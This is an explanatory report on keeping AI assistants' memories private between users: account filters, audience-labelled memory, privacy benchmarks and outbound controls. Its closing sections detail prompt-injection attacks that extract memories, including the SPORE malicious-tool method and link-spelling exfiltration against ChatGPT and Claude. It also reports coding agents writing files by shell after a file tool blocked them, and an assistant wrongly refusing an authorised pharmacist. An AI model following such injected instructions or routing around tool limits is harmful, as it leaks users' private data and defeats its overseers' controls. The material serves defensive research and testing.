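
Late filtering also did badly in other benchmarks when few items qualified. In *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), graph search with late filtering often failed under strict filters, while cluster indexes found matches reliably. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) reports that late filtering also lost speed fastest. In the same benchmark, a method called UNG, which searches only the part of the graph with the right label, became faster as the filter became stricter. Its recall approached 100 per cent when labels had to match exactly, as account numbers do in an account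 filter.

More reassuring results often come from tests with much looser filters. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) reports that most methods performed steadily when 20 to 80 per cent of items passed the filter. *EMA* (2026) presents an index that answered 1.2 to 28 times as many queries per second as the fastest competing method at 95 per cent recall, with filters that let through 1 to 100 per cent of items. In a service with a million users, a filter for one account may let through only 0.0001 per cent.

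For personal memory, though, a service can avoid most of this trouble by looking up the account's items by owner and comparing the question with all of them, which loses no recall. The strictest filter that Amanbayev and colleagues tested left about 780 reviews, which would be a large memory for one person. By comparison, the 766 users in Garimella's analysis had about 16 saved memories each. Comparing a question with 780 embeddings of 1,536 numbers takes about 1.2 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in around a millisecond. Approximate indexes are worth having for organisations with very large stores, or for assistants that search years of full conversations.

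### Paths around the filter

Every way of reading an item needs the account check, and *Qwen-Planner-Agent* recommends it for both direct access and semantic search.

Direct access by item number is the best-known gap. In the customer service described earlier, it let agents read items from unrelated groups. Munirathinam describes a similar gap in memorywire that affected changes to memory. In memorywire, a person can approve, reject or merge proposed memories on a web page. A reviewer for one agent who guessed or collected another agent's item numbers could have tampered with that agent's memory. The software now accepts an approval or rejection only if the item number and owning agent match and the item is still pending. It gives the same reply whichever condition fails, so a reviewer can't use the error messages to find out which items exist. Long random item numbers are harder to guess,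 but they often appear in links and logs, so the check is still needed.

Caches store finished results for reuse. If a service stores an answer under the text of the question alone, Ben may ask the same question as Ana and receive an answer that draws on her memory. The cache key therefore has to include the account. Deletion also has to cover the cache, or the cache may keep supplying an item that Ana has removed.

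A cache can leak information through timing even if it never shows Ben any of Ana's text. Suppose the service saves the result of a slow processing step and reuses it for any account that sends the same input. Ben could type a sentence about a merger between two named companies. If the reply is consistently faster than replies to similar sentences, that suggests somebody has recently sent the same sentence. Munirathinam notes a related risk in memory search. Search speed depends partly on the number of results, so a patient attacker could in principle tell whether a matching memory exists. He didn't measure this risk, and ordinary network delays would make the attack harder. Separate caches for each account prevent the leak between accounts, but the service then has to repeat some work.

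Background summarising jobs run when nobody is signed in, so they have no session to take an account number from. They can also usually read the whole store. The safe way is to process one account at a time, with access to that account only. The background process in memorywire, for example, handles each combination of agent and user separately. If a developer puts several users' chats into one model request to save money, the model may write about Ana's divorce in Ben's summary. The database would then record Ben as the owner, so later filters would show it to him even if they worked correctly.

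Logs often contain whole contexts and answers, and support staff may be able to search them across all accounts. A service that separates its memory store by account but copies every context into one searchable log still pools the memories in those contexts.

Subagents are assistants that another agent starts to do part of a task. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) found that a subagent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, can receive everything in its parent's context, including the chat history and tool settings. Retrieval filters don't run because the subagent receives this context without retrieving it. If the parent has been answering several people in a shared channel, the subagent gets all their messages. Cai and colleagues propose labelling parts of the parent's memory by sensitivity and passing on only what the subagent's role requires, which would depend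 on accurate labels.

An agent that lacks permission for an action can also ask an agent that has it to act instead. Ji and colleagues apply an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, to this problem. A memory service should therefore check the account for which the task began, as well as the rights of the agent that makes the final request.

### When the filter has the wrong account

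In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) built a central memory layer for several agents that help the same person. During development, they found that using the calling agent's identifier as the user's identifier mixed up different users' data when several trials ran at once.

The replacement tries four sources in order: an identifier attached to the request, the most recently registered session, a list of identifiers seen before and, finally, the calling agent's own identifier. Only the first identifies who is making the current request, and the last is the same shortcut that caused the original problem. Another part of the system infers the user from items it has already retrieved, so some retrieval happens before the system has identified whose memory it should read.

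Lum and Zhang acknowledge that a malicious agent might register itself as a user's latest session before the real one does, and the filter would then enforce access for the wrong person. They didn't test this attack. They report that no agent retrieved another agent's private items in 450 trials, but that result is about privacy between agents and can't show that the system always identified the right user.

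Their system treats an item with a missing sharing setting as private, and it should be just as strict when the user's identity is missing. An assistant that can't tell who is asking can still answer without memory. The user may have to repeat a preference, but that is much less harmful than revealing a stranger's medical history to them.

### The notes of coding agents

Coding agents keep their notes in files on the user's machine, where separating memory by account is often not enough. A freelance programmer may work for two competing clients under one login. Claude Code keeps its automatic notes separately for each project, but Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's) all load notes from a user-level file in every project. If that file held a remark about one client's unreleased product, the remark would enter the agent's context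 during work for the other client. Deleting the file didn't fully remove a saved note, because a copy stayed in the session transcript.

Restricting an agent's file tool to certain folders doesn't reliably confine the agent if it also has a shell. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even with approval prompts switched off. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent used shell commands to write the file, four times after the file tool had blocked it. These tests covered writing, but a shell can usually read files too. A developer who gives each customer a memory folder has the same weakness if only the memory tool checks the path and the agent also has a shell.

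Running two customers' agents under one operating-system user is also risky. Li and colleagues found that one process could read secrets, such as access keys, from another process of the same user. Subagents don't narrow these rights, since in all 45 runs a subagent had the same ability as its parent to write outside the project folder. It is safer to give each customer a separate container holding only that customer's files, so that the operating system enforces the boundary for every tool.

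### Testing with two accounts

A developer can check most of these paths with two test accounts. The developer plants a different invented fact in each, such as an aunt's boat with a name that appears nowhere else, so that coincidence can't explain its appearance in the wrong account. Each account should first recall its own fact by every path that is supposed to return it, because otherwise a broken feature will look secure.

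The tester then tries to reach A's fact from B, and repeats the whole test with A and B swapped. The tester should inspect the context as well as the answer, because the model may receive another user's item without mentioning it.

| Path | What the tester does from account B | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Asks for A's fact directly, in other words and through related subjects | The context contains none of A's items |
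| Item number | Tries to read, change and delete A's item by its number | The reply is the same as for a number that doesn't exist, and A's item is unchanged |
| Cache | Repeats a question that A has just asked, and compares response times with those for new questions | B gets neither A's answer nor a consistently faster reply |
| Background jobs | Waits until the service has summarised both accounts | B's summary doesn't contain A's fact |
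| Logs and exports | Exports B's data, and has support staff search the logs for A's fact | The export doesn't contain it, and staff find it only in A's records |
| Subagents | Gets the assistant to delegate a memory search | The subagent can retrieve only B's items |
| Identity | Sends requests with a missing, altered or expired session, then many valid requests from A and B at once | The service refuses the faulty requests and never mixes up the valid ones |

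Late filtering needs a different test because it makes the owner's items disappear from the results without necessarily exposing them. The tester can fill other accounts with thousands of notes similar to A's fact and check that A still recalls it.

A few test runs can easily miss a fault that appears only sometimes. Li and colleagues note that five successes in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 57 per cent. By the same calculation, five runs without a leak are compatible with leaks in as many as 43 per cent of requests. It takes about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to roughly 1 per cent, which is still far too high for a service with millions of users. A missing check on item numbers will usually show up on the first attempt, so the tester should use most of the runs for simultaneous requests, where identity mix-ups are most likely.

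## The case for checking who is present before an item is recalled

Separating memory by account isn't enough for an assistant that talks to other people on its owner's behalf. Suppose Omar, an architect, lets his assistant answer emails and group chats about a building job. Alice, the builder, tells the assistant privately that her firm is short of cash. A week later Bob, the electrician, asks it whether he might be paid late. Both conversations are in Omar's account, so even a perfect account filter would let the assistant retrieve Alice's remark when answering Bob. Similarity search would probably rank the remark first, because it is so relevant to his question.

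*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes current multi-agent frameworks as either sharing all memory or giving each agent its own store. Neither suits Omar, because sharing everything would expose what Alice told him privately, while a separate store for each conversation would stop Bob from asking privately about a date the whole group had agreed on. Liu points out that labelling items by person is also too coarse, because the label "Alice" doesn't distinguish what she said in front of Bob from what she told only Omar.

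Liu instead proposes labeling each item with its audience, the people or agents entitled to see it. The audience is normally everyone who was in the conversation when the assistant recorded the item. The software recalls the item only if everyone now present is in its audience.

### A group fact, a private fact and a public fact

Write *V* for the people in the current conversation and Aud(*m*) for the audience of memory item *m*. The software may put *m* into the context only if

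*V* ⊆ Aud(*m*)

which means that every member of *V* is also a member of Aud(*m*). Omar always counts as present, because the assistant acts for him. The table applies the rule to three items, with each item's audience in brackets.

| Who is in the conversation | Handover moved to 12 May (Omar, Alice, Bob) | Alice's firm is short of cash (Omar, Alice) | Omar's office closes on Fridays (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
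| Omar alone | Recalled | Recalled | Recalled |
| Omar and Alice | Recalled | Recalled | Recalled |
| Omar and Bob | Recalled | Left out | Recalled |
| Omar, Alice and Bob | Recalled | Left out | Recalled |
| Omar, Alice, Bob and Carol, a new painter | Left out | Left out | Recalled |
| Omar and someone the software can't identify | Left out | Left out | Recalled |

In a private chat, Bob can ask about the handover because he was in the group that discussed it. He can't retrieve information about Alice's finances, even in a group chat that includes her. Adding a person to a conversation can only reduce what the assistant recalls, and when Omar is alone with the assistant, it can recall everything.

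The software makes this decision before it calls the model. Liu argues that filtering the answer afterwards would be too late because the model would already have read the private item. The model might then use the item without quoting it, for instance by advising Bob to ask for payment in advance.

### Where the labels come from

Liu published the basic rule in August 2026. A second paper in September, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), extends it to the whole life of a memory item, starting when the assistant saves it.

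When the assistant saves an item, ordinary code reads the list of participants from the email or chat service that carries the conversation. Another piece of code, the identity resolver, matches Bob's email address, chat account and phone number to one person. The label depends only on the people, so an email thread and a group chat with the same three members have the same audience.

The model can't set or change the label. If a message in Alice's private chat contains hidden instructions to show it to everyone, the message's audience is still Omar and Alice. The hidden text could mislead either of them, but it can't change the message's permissions to reach Bob.

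The system fails closed both when saving and when recalling. If it can't tell who was present when someone stated a fact, it doesn't save the fact. If the current list of participants is missing, out of date or contradictory, it assumes anyone might be reading and recalls only public items.

Omar may later decide that Bob should know about Alice's cash problem. He can then make an explicit grant, which approves that one item for one additional audience, Omar and Bob. The software admits an item if a single audience, original or granted, includes everyone present. Alice's item can therefore come up in Omar's chat with Alice and in his chat with Bob, but not in a chat with both of them. If the software merged the two audiences, Alice might learn in front of Bob that Omar had passed on her secret.

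To withdraw a grant, the software deletes its record, which takes effect from the next model call. Liu didn't test withdrawal.

### Summaries with mixed sources

Derived items need their own rules, because a summary can reveal a private fact outside the conversation it came from. Suppose the assistant is about to summarise the building job from the group chat and Alice's private chat. Liu allows four ways of handling this.

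| Treatment | When the system uses it | What happens to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Split by audience | The sources can stay separate | Omar, Alice and Bob can see a summary of the group chat, and Omar and Alice can see another of their private chat |
| Intersect audiences | The text can't sensibly be divided | There is one summary, which only the people in both audiences can see: Omar and Alice |
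| Grant | Omar approves this exact summary for another audience | The summary keeps its own label and gains one more permitted audience |
| Suppress | The software can't trace every source, or a source was available only through a grant | The software doesn't save the summary, or quarantines it so that the assistant can't recall it |

Taking the union of the audiences would be a dangerous mistake, because anyone entitled to one source could then read the whole summary. Bob would learn about Alice's finances because he had been in the group chat.

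Permission to access a source never extends to a summary made from it. Otherwise, Omar could withdraw Bob's access to Alice's remark, and Bob would still have access to a summary that repeated it.

Intersection keeps more memory usable than suppression does. In eight matched test cases, Liu found that the derived item stayed available every time under intersection and never under blanket suppression. But when a summary covers 20 conversations with different clients, the intersection may contain only Omar, so splitting the summary will often be more useful.

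Both approaches need a record of which sources went into each summary. In the system Liu audited for the August paper, one part of the store held summaries about particular people and things without recording their sources, so the software had to withhold them from everyone but the owner. A provider that already has years of summaries without source records would face the same problem and might have to rebuild them from the original chats.

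### What the guarantee depends on

Liu proves that, under stated assumptions, no model call receives an item the rule excludes, and an exhaustive search returns every item the rule allows. An assistant may still answer poorly, because it normally takes only the top few results and may miss the one it needs.

The proof is short, since the rule is a simple test of membership, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting the assumptions:

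- The email or chat service reports the real participants. Someone who forges Alice's identity gets Alice's access.
- The identity resolver matches each address or number to the right person.
- The stored labels, grants and records of sources are correct.
- The code that applies the rule has no relevant bugs.
- Every path from memory to the context runs the check, using one fixed snapshot of the permissions for each model call. A retry counts as a new call and needs a new check.

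The model isn't on this list, because the guarantee covers only what the model receives.

Developers who build on someone else's software can easily miss the requirement to check every path. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a guide to the database company Neo4j's memory software, warns that not every read filters by the fields stored with an item. One of the software's message searches accepts a session number but doesn't filter by it, so a developer could label every message with the correct audience and still retrieve messages for the wrong people.

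The guarantee also doesn't stop a prompt injection from making the assistant send out items that the rule admits. When Omar works alone, the rule admits every item. Preventing such leaks requires controls on outgoing data, some of which use similar labels.

### The test on 10,000 synthetic histories

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated histories, each a set of conversations among several people. The generator first fixed the facts, the people present and the correct answers, then wrote the text from templates. Some questions asked for a fact from another conversation, some had competing facts about other people, and some could be answered only from information that those present weren't allowed to see.

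Liu built two versions of the system, one with a flat store and one with a graph of the relationships between items. Neither put a forbidden item into any of their 200,000 contexts. Retrieval that ignored audiences exposed at least one forbidden item in 82 per cent of its 100,000 contexts.

The audience rule also improved recall. Recall@5 is the share of relevant items that appear among the five retrieved. Only items that the people present may see count as relevant.

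| Retrieval method | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Either version of the audience rule | 0.972 |
| Rank everything, keep 20 candidates, then remove forbidden items | 0.972 |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0.740 |
| Ignore audiences | 0.674 |

The audience rule improves on retrieval without audiences by 0.30 because it removes some of the facts competing for the five places. If the assistant knows eight people's appointment times, a question about Bob's appointment can retrieve other people's, and the rule removes those that Bob may not see. For the one type of question where Liu varied the number of competing facts, both approaches scored 0.974 with no competing facts. With eight, retrieval without audiences fell to 0.616 and the audience rule stayed at 0.974. On three public sets of conversations without such competition, all the methods had equal recall. A busy assistant may well have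 many competing facts in memory, but the size of the gain depends on how many the generator created.

Late filtering did just as well here because there were only eight competing facts, too few to fill its 20 places. In a large shared store, other accounts' items can easily fill them all.

Liu had also set a joint hypothesis in advance: the rule would improve recall, this advantage would grow with the number of competing facts, and fewer answers would attribute one person's fact to another. The results confirmed the first two parts but not the third, so the joint hypothesis was not established. Retrieval without audiences misattributed facts in only 7 of 9,984 judged answers, and the two versions of the rule never did so in nearly 10,000 answers each. The planned statistical test could not have confirmed this difference of about 0.07 percentage points, because it subtracts at least 0.17 points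 from the observed difference. A simpler test does find the difference significant, but Liu hadn't planned to use it.

### Why zero leakage was expected

The result of zero forbidden items in 200,000 contexts follows from how the system works, so it isn't strong evidence. The software removes every item whose label excludes someone present, and the generator supplies the correct labels and participants, so only a bug could let a forbidden item through. Liu acknowledges that the result holds by construction. The same is true of the August paper's finding of no leaks in 79 synthetic scenarios.

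In the more informative tests, Liu introduced deliberate faults, such as reversing the membership test or merging the audiences of a summary's sources, and the test suite caught all 71 faulty versions. This suggests the suite would detect many ordinary programming errors, though it can't cover a path the developer forgot to include.

Synthetic histories can't show how often a real service gets the list of participants wrong, whether people are happy with what the rule hides, or how often ordinary assistants leak. The 82 per cent figure comes from histories that Liu designed to contain tempting private facts, so the rate in real conversations could be far lower.

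The experiment was also narrow, with one answering model and retrieval that compared words rather than embeddings. AI models judged the answers that needed interpretation, and Liu had not yet run the planned check of how consistently they did so. That affects the counts of wrong answers, but not the counts of forbidden items or the recall scores, which came directly from the retrieved records.

### Permissions by role instead of by presence

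*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the consulting firm Accenture, takes a different approach to sharing memory within an organisation. Administrators decide who may use which AI agents and which agents may use which resources, such as databases. These permissions form two access graphs, which can change over time.

Each memory item records the agents and resources that helped produce it. An agent serving a user can read the item only if the user currently has access to all of those agents and the serving agent currently has access to all of those resources. For example, if the finance agent produced an item from the sales database, Bob needs access to the finance agent, and the agent answering him needs access to the sales database.

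This suits knowledge tied to a job. When Carol joins the finance team, an administrator changes her permissions and she can benefit from what the agents learned before she arrived. In one test with five users asking about news articles, sharing memory reduced searches and other resource calls by up to 61 per cent compared with separate memories, with accuracy above 0.90.

The access graphs are less suited to protecting Alice's secret. Alice and Bob may both be allowed to use Omar's project assistant, and her remark needed no restricted database, so the graphs would not hide it from Bob. To protect it, the system must keep the remark in private memory or remove the sensitive part before sharing it. In the experiments, a language model did that editing, and Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that their use of language models can occasionally lead to policy breaches. *AIM* (2026), a later multi-user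 design, does not rely on a model when memories are read, because it excludes private memories in the retrieval index.

An organisation could reasonably use role-based permissions for lessons about how to do the work and audience labels for what people say in conversation.

### When a permitted fact is still out of place

A fact can be inappropriate to mention even to someone entitled to see it. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient's diagnosis can appropriately be shared with a doctor, but usually not in a letter to a landlord. Of these factors,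 Liu's rule covers only the recipient.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models respect these norms when they write messages for a user. The researchers created ten fictional people with about 147 personal details each. They gave a model all of one person's details and asked it to write to a particular recipient, such as a bank or an employer. GPT-5 had labelled which details each message needed and which it should leave out, playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers used only the labels that were the same in all three roles.

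The violation rate below is the share of details that a model revealed at least once in a message where they didn't belong, over about 46 tasks per person with five attempts each. Completeness is the average share of necessary details the model included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

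One message negotiating a lease told the landlord about the user's suspended nursing licence. But these rates are cumulative, so they don't mean that a quarter or more of the details appeared in every unsuitable message. A detail with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one message has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 200. GPT-5's rate was 0.1 per cent after one task, but it rose to 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks and 25.1 per cent with five attempts at each. The cumulative rate is probably more relevant for somebody who uses an assistant every day.

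Telling GPT-5 to be careful reduced violations, but the model also left out more of the information the messages needed. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training that looks harmless, such as training a model to be more helpful, can worsen its judgement on this test.

The test has weaknesses. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many memories make sense only alongside others and that a large part of the released data has no labels. Some of those gaps are deliberate because Mireshghallah and colleagues left out the cases on which the three roles disagreed. The models are also out of date.

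Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models, including the recent Kimi K3, on 265 workplace scenarios. It labels separately whether a task needs a fact and who may see it. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know that somebody is busy at ten, but not that they have a medical appointment. Gupta and colleagues found that even leading models don't reliably restrict facts to authorised users.

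An audience rule could prevent only some of these failures. If Omar asks for a letter to his landlord while alone with the assistant, the rule allows the letter to include everything the assistant remembers about him. Treating the landlord as present would block anything Omar hadn't already shared with the landlord, including the proof of income he needs for the letter. Omar would then have to approve those items one by one, or the model would still have to choose what to include.

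Permitted items can also reveal something new when the assistant combines them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 invented cases in which no single conversation reveals a sensitive fact but several together do. In one, remarks from separate conversations together show that the user is repaying overdue rent under a particular scheme. The assistant must then write a message changing the payment date, which doesn't require naming the scheme. Across six memory systems, an assistant using the small model Qwen3.5-9B revealed the full sensitive fact in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases.

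Checking items one at a time might not prevent this. If Bob had heard all the remarks over several months, he would be entitled to each one, but he might never have put them together himself.

### Lost memories and mistaken identities

One objection to audience labels is that they will make assistants fail to recall things that people reasonably expect them to know. When Carol joins the building project, the assistant can't recall the group's earlier items in any conversation that includes her. Similarly, if Alice and Bob each tell the assistant privately that the roof is leaking, it can't recall either remark in a chat with both of them, even though they both already know about the leak.

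Liu accepts this overblocking because deciding that Alice and Bob know the same thing would require the software to interpret what they said, and a wrong guess could expose a secret. Omar can grant Carol's new group access to individual items, but doing that for hundreds of them would be tedious. A practical product would need to let him approve a whole project's history at once, perhaps after looking through it.

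Tests of other systems show that the loss of useful answers can be large. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants that share memory among many people, such as the staff, patients and relatives at a clinic. It compares ordinary retrieval with retrieval that also considers who is asking and what the access policy allows. With GPT-5.4 in the medical scenarios, adding this information reduced access violations from 25.0 to 10.9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests answered properly from 64.8 to 37.1 per cent. In one example, the assistant refused to give an authorised pharmacist a patient's current medication list. In the office scenarios, though, violations fell from 29.8 to 19.9 per cent and the share of requests answered properly rose slightly, from 74.0 to 76.0 per cent.

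Those figures don't directly measure Liu's audience rule. Some of the loss in GateMem came from the model becoming too cautious, and the policy information wasn't a strict barrier, since some violations remained. Liu couldn't run the rule on GateMem because none of its 2,218 test questions has the necessary audience labels.

Liu's own trial in an existing assistant did show some lost recall. In 42 scenarios with five answers each, AI review marked 195 of 210 answers correct. In the other 15, all from three scenarios, the assistant wrongly declined to answer. Those scenarios involved a granted item, an intersected summary and overlapping audiences, which are some of the harder cases the September paper was meant to handle.

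A more serious objection is that the approach depends on knowing who is present. If the identity resolver matches Bob's new phone number to Alice, the software will apply the rule as if Bob were Alice. The software also can't detect someone reading over Bob's shoulder or stop Bob from forwarding what he reads.

Even so, the software can at least respond cautiously when it detects that the evidence is poor. Liu compared four ways of handling missing, conflicting or otherwise faulty identity information. The figures count test opportunities that arose before anyone had resolved the identity problem.

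| Policy | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as if the identity were right | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Recall only public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Hold new items back until the identity is clear | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Let only the owner see new items until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

Restricting doubtful items to the owner looks like the best default, because it exposed nothing and lost the fewest permitted items of the three cautious policies. It also lets Omar correct the label. None of these policies helps when the software makes an error with high confidence, so a service should ask people to confirm a new address or phone number before linking it to somebody already on record.

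## The case for controlling what the assistant sends out

Account filters and audience rules control what the model reads, so neither can stop an assistant that follows hidden instructions from sending its owner's memories to a stranger. A service therefore also needs to control what the assistant sends out. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. Ordinary Claude chat has all three, because it has memory and its tool for opening web pages can both bring in hostile instructions and carry data away in the addresses it requests. Removing any one of the three stops the attack, but people want their assistants to have all of them.

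### How a malicious tool collects memories

Gao and colleagues published the malicious-tool attack mentioned earlier, called SPORE, in July 2026. The attacker offers developers a useful tool, such as a weather service, on a marketplace for online tools. The tool runs on the attacker's server, so the attacker can change its replies after developers install it. The attacker never signs in as the victim and can't see the memory store or the assistant's instructions.

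SPORE exploits the way many agents use each tool reply as the query for their next memory search. A hostile reply has to make the assistant call the tool again with the recalled items as parameters, and also steer the search towards items the attacker hasn't seen. If one text does both, the fixed instruction distorts every search and the agent keeps retrieving the same few records. Gao and colleagues adapted MEXTRA to work through a tool in this way, and it extracted only 3 per cent of the store.

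SPORE sends the instruction and the topic separately. The tool's first reply contains only the instruction, which stays in the current conversation's history. Later replies contain only a topic, so the attacker can steer each search precisely. The attacker's software picks topics far from the records it already has, to reach new parts of the store.

The limit on tool calls per question would normally end the theft quickly. Before the assistant reaches that limit, the tool sends a last reply that lets the assistant answer the user but leaves behind text that can restart the collection. That text may stay in the current chat, or the assistant may save it as a memory item and retrieve it in a later chat when the user asks about something similar.

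### How much SPORE extracted

The researchers filled a victim's memory with 200 records from real conversations between patients and doctors. They tested three models with a plain store that searches by similarity. With GPT-5-mini, they also tried a store that writes general conclusions from recent records and a selective one that decides when to search and condenses long exchanges. The table gives the percentage of the 200 records that the attacker received.

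| Model and store | 200 uses of the tool | 20 uses, with further questions in the same chats | One use, then 200 routine questions in new chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain | 80.0 | 47.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 75.5 | 42.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat, plain | 69.0 | 30.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, with conclusions | 71.0 | 27.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, selective | 55.0 | 30.5 | 69.5 |

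The first column is the condition the paper calls unlimited, which in practice means one tool call per record in the store. That is a lot for most tools but plausible for a web search service.

The last column is more worrying, because a single use of the tool extracted most of the records. The attack restarted whenever the assistant retrieved the planted memory. But the researchers wrote the later questions to resemble the planted text, which helped the attacker. The rate fell to 42 per cent with the least similar questions they tried.

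The attack was less effective on 200 records from everyday personal dialogues. With GPT-5-mini and the plain store, it extracted 57.5 per cent of them after 200 uses and 44 per cent after 20. The selective store reduced those figures to 26.5 and 14 per cent. Searching memory only when necessary therefore seems to help, although it protected the medical records much less.

A victim might also notice that something was wrong. During the attack with 200 uses, GPT-5-mini properly answered only 61.5 per cent of the user's questions, though Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84 per cent. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may follow an attack's instructions less often.

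Gao and colleagues also tried SPORE on Dify and Coze, two platforms that companies use to build agents, with Mem0 as the memory system and their own test data. In the three conditions, in the table's order, it extracted 53.0, 46.5 and 34.0 per cent on Dify and 60.5, 67.5 and 29.5 per cent on Coze. Only three of these six figures exceed 50 per cent, although the paper says that most do. Even the lowest is about 60 of 200 medical records.

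They tested two defences, both in the condition with 200 uses. Response filtering, in which a second model checks each tool reply for hidden instructions, reduced extraction from 80.0 to 54.0 per cent. Prompt hardening, which adds an instruction not to transmit private data, reduced it to 32.5 per cent. Both defences depend on a model reading hostile text correctly, and the attacker can keep rewording that text until it works.

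The paper doesn't report how much ordinary work these defences disrupted, but filters can disrupt a lot. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results on AgentDojo, a common test in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. An injection detector reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 61 to 32 per cent.

### Four attacks on ChatGPT and Claude

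Security researchers have also gotten the two best-known assistants to leak private information. They demonstrated the attacks on their own accounts and reported them to the companies.

The oldest is SpAIware, from 2024. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post by security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, describes how a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. In every later chat, the Mac app sent the attacker the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, hidden in the address of an invisible image. OpenAI already had a check for unsafe addresses, but each app had to apply it, and the Mac app didn't. OpenAI closed this channel that September. Web pages could still plant memories, so another outgoing channel would have made the attack possible again.

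In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported attacks that could reach users' memories and chat history. By then, OpenAI was checking most links and images before ChatGPT displayed them, but the check always approved links to Bing's domain. Bing's search results use tracking links on that domain that forward visitors to other sites. Tenable got Bing to list one page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT could then spell out private information by displaying the matching links in order. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws, but several attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5 when Tenable published.

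Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack that began with an email. If the user asked ChatGPT to do anything in Gmail, it read the attacker's message along with the rest of the inbox. The attack could reach chat history, memories, and connected services such as Google Drive and GitHub. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address, so the email supplied a complete address for each letter and digit. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's security software couldn't block them. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, but doesn't explain how.

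In the most recent case, from July 2026, Paul (2026, *The Memory Heist*) got Claude to reveal his name, employer and home town while it appeared to be doing an ordinary task on the web. Claude's summary of his chats and its search tool gave it access to much more information about him.

Claude could open an address only if it came from the user, a web search or a page that Claude had already opened. When Paul asked Claude to put his name into an address, the tool blocked the request. He then built a site whose first page linked to one page for each letter, and each of those linked to pages for the next letter. By following the links, Claude spelled out the information without writing an address. Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop with a security check that required AI assistants to identify their users.

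According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no reward. It fixed the problem by no longer letting Claude's web tool open links from pages the tool had fetched. The weakness had been public for months. In September, Willison (2025) pointed out that the rule also allowed addresses that didn't come from the user, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, listed previously fetched pages as a permitted source and warned that some risk remained.

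Anthropic has also tried to keep hostile instructions out of memory. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, from April 2026, reports that Claude's instructions now forbid it to save commands word for word. Rehberger found it harder to plant lasting instructions in reasoning models such as Opus, but in one test the model identified the attack and still did what the attacker wanted.

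### Approved addresses and the slow channel

The Claude and ChatGPT cases show why restricting links slows a leak but may not stop it. A choice among *n* links reveals up to log₂ *n* bits. Paul's pages offered links for 26 letters and a hyphen, so each click revealed one character, or up to log₂ 27 (about 4.8) bits.

Preventing the assistant from writing its own addresses is still far better than no restriction. Anthropic's developer tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters, so an assistant that could write its own might send a 200-character memory item in one request. If it could only choose among existing links, each standing for one character, it would need 200 requests. Developers can limit the number of requests, although Anthropic sets no limit by default. A limit of ten would stop most of that item but could still let out a ten-letter name. An attacker who only wants to know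 whether someone has diabetes needs the assistant to choose just once between two links.

Anthropic's fix blocks Paul's method but makes research somewhat harder, because Claude can no longer click from one page to the next. Search results are still a possible channel. Tenable's attack on ChatGPT used pages that the attacker had gotten a search engine to index, and someone could try the same with Claude. Getting Claude to search for one planted page after another would probably be slower and easier to spot than Paul's method.

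A stricter control lets the assistant contact only sites on an approved list. This suits a company agent that needs only five internal systems. It would make a general assistant much less useful, since nobody can list in advance every site a user might want to read.

Approved sites can also send data to an attacker if they redirect to other sites. Tenable's attack got past OpenAI's check because Bing's links forward to other sites. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* found a link on Anthropic's domain that would forward a visitor anywhere. The attack used this link to bring victims in, but the link could also have weakened any list that approved the domain. To prevent this, the software should check every address in a chain of redirects, including the last one.

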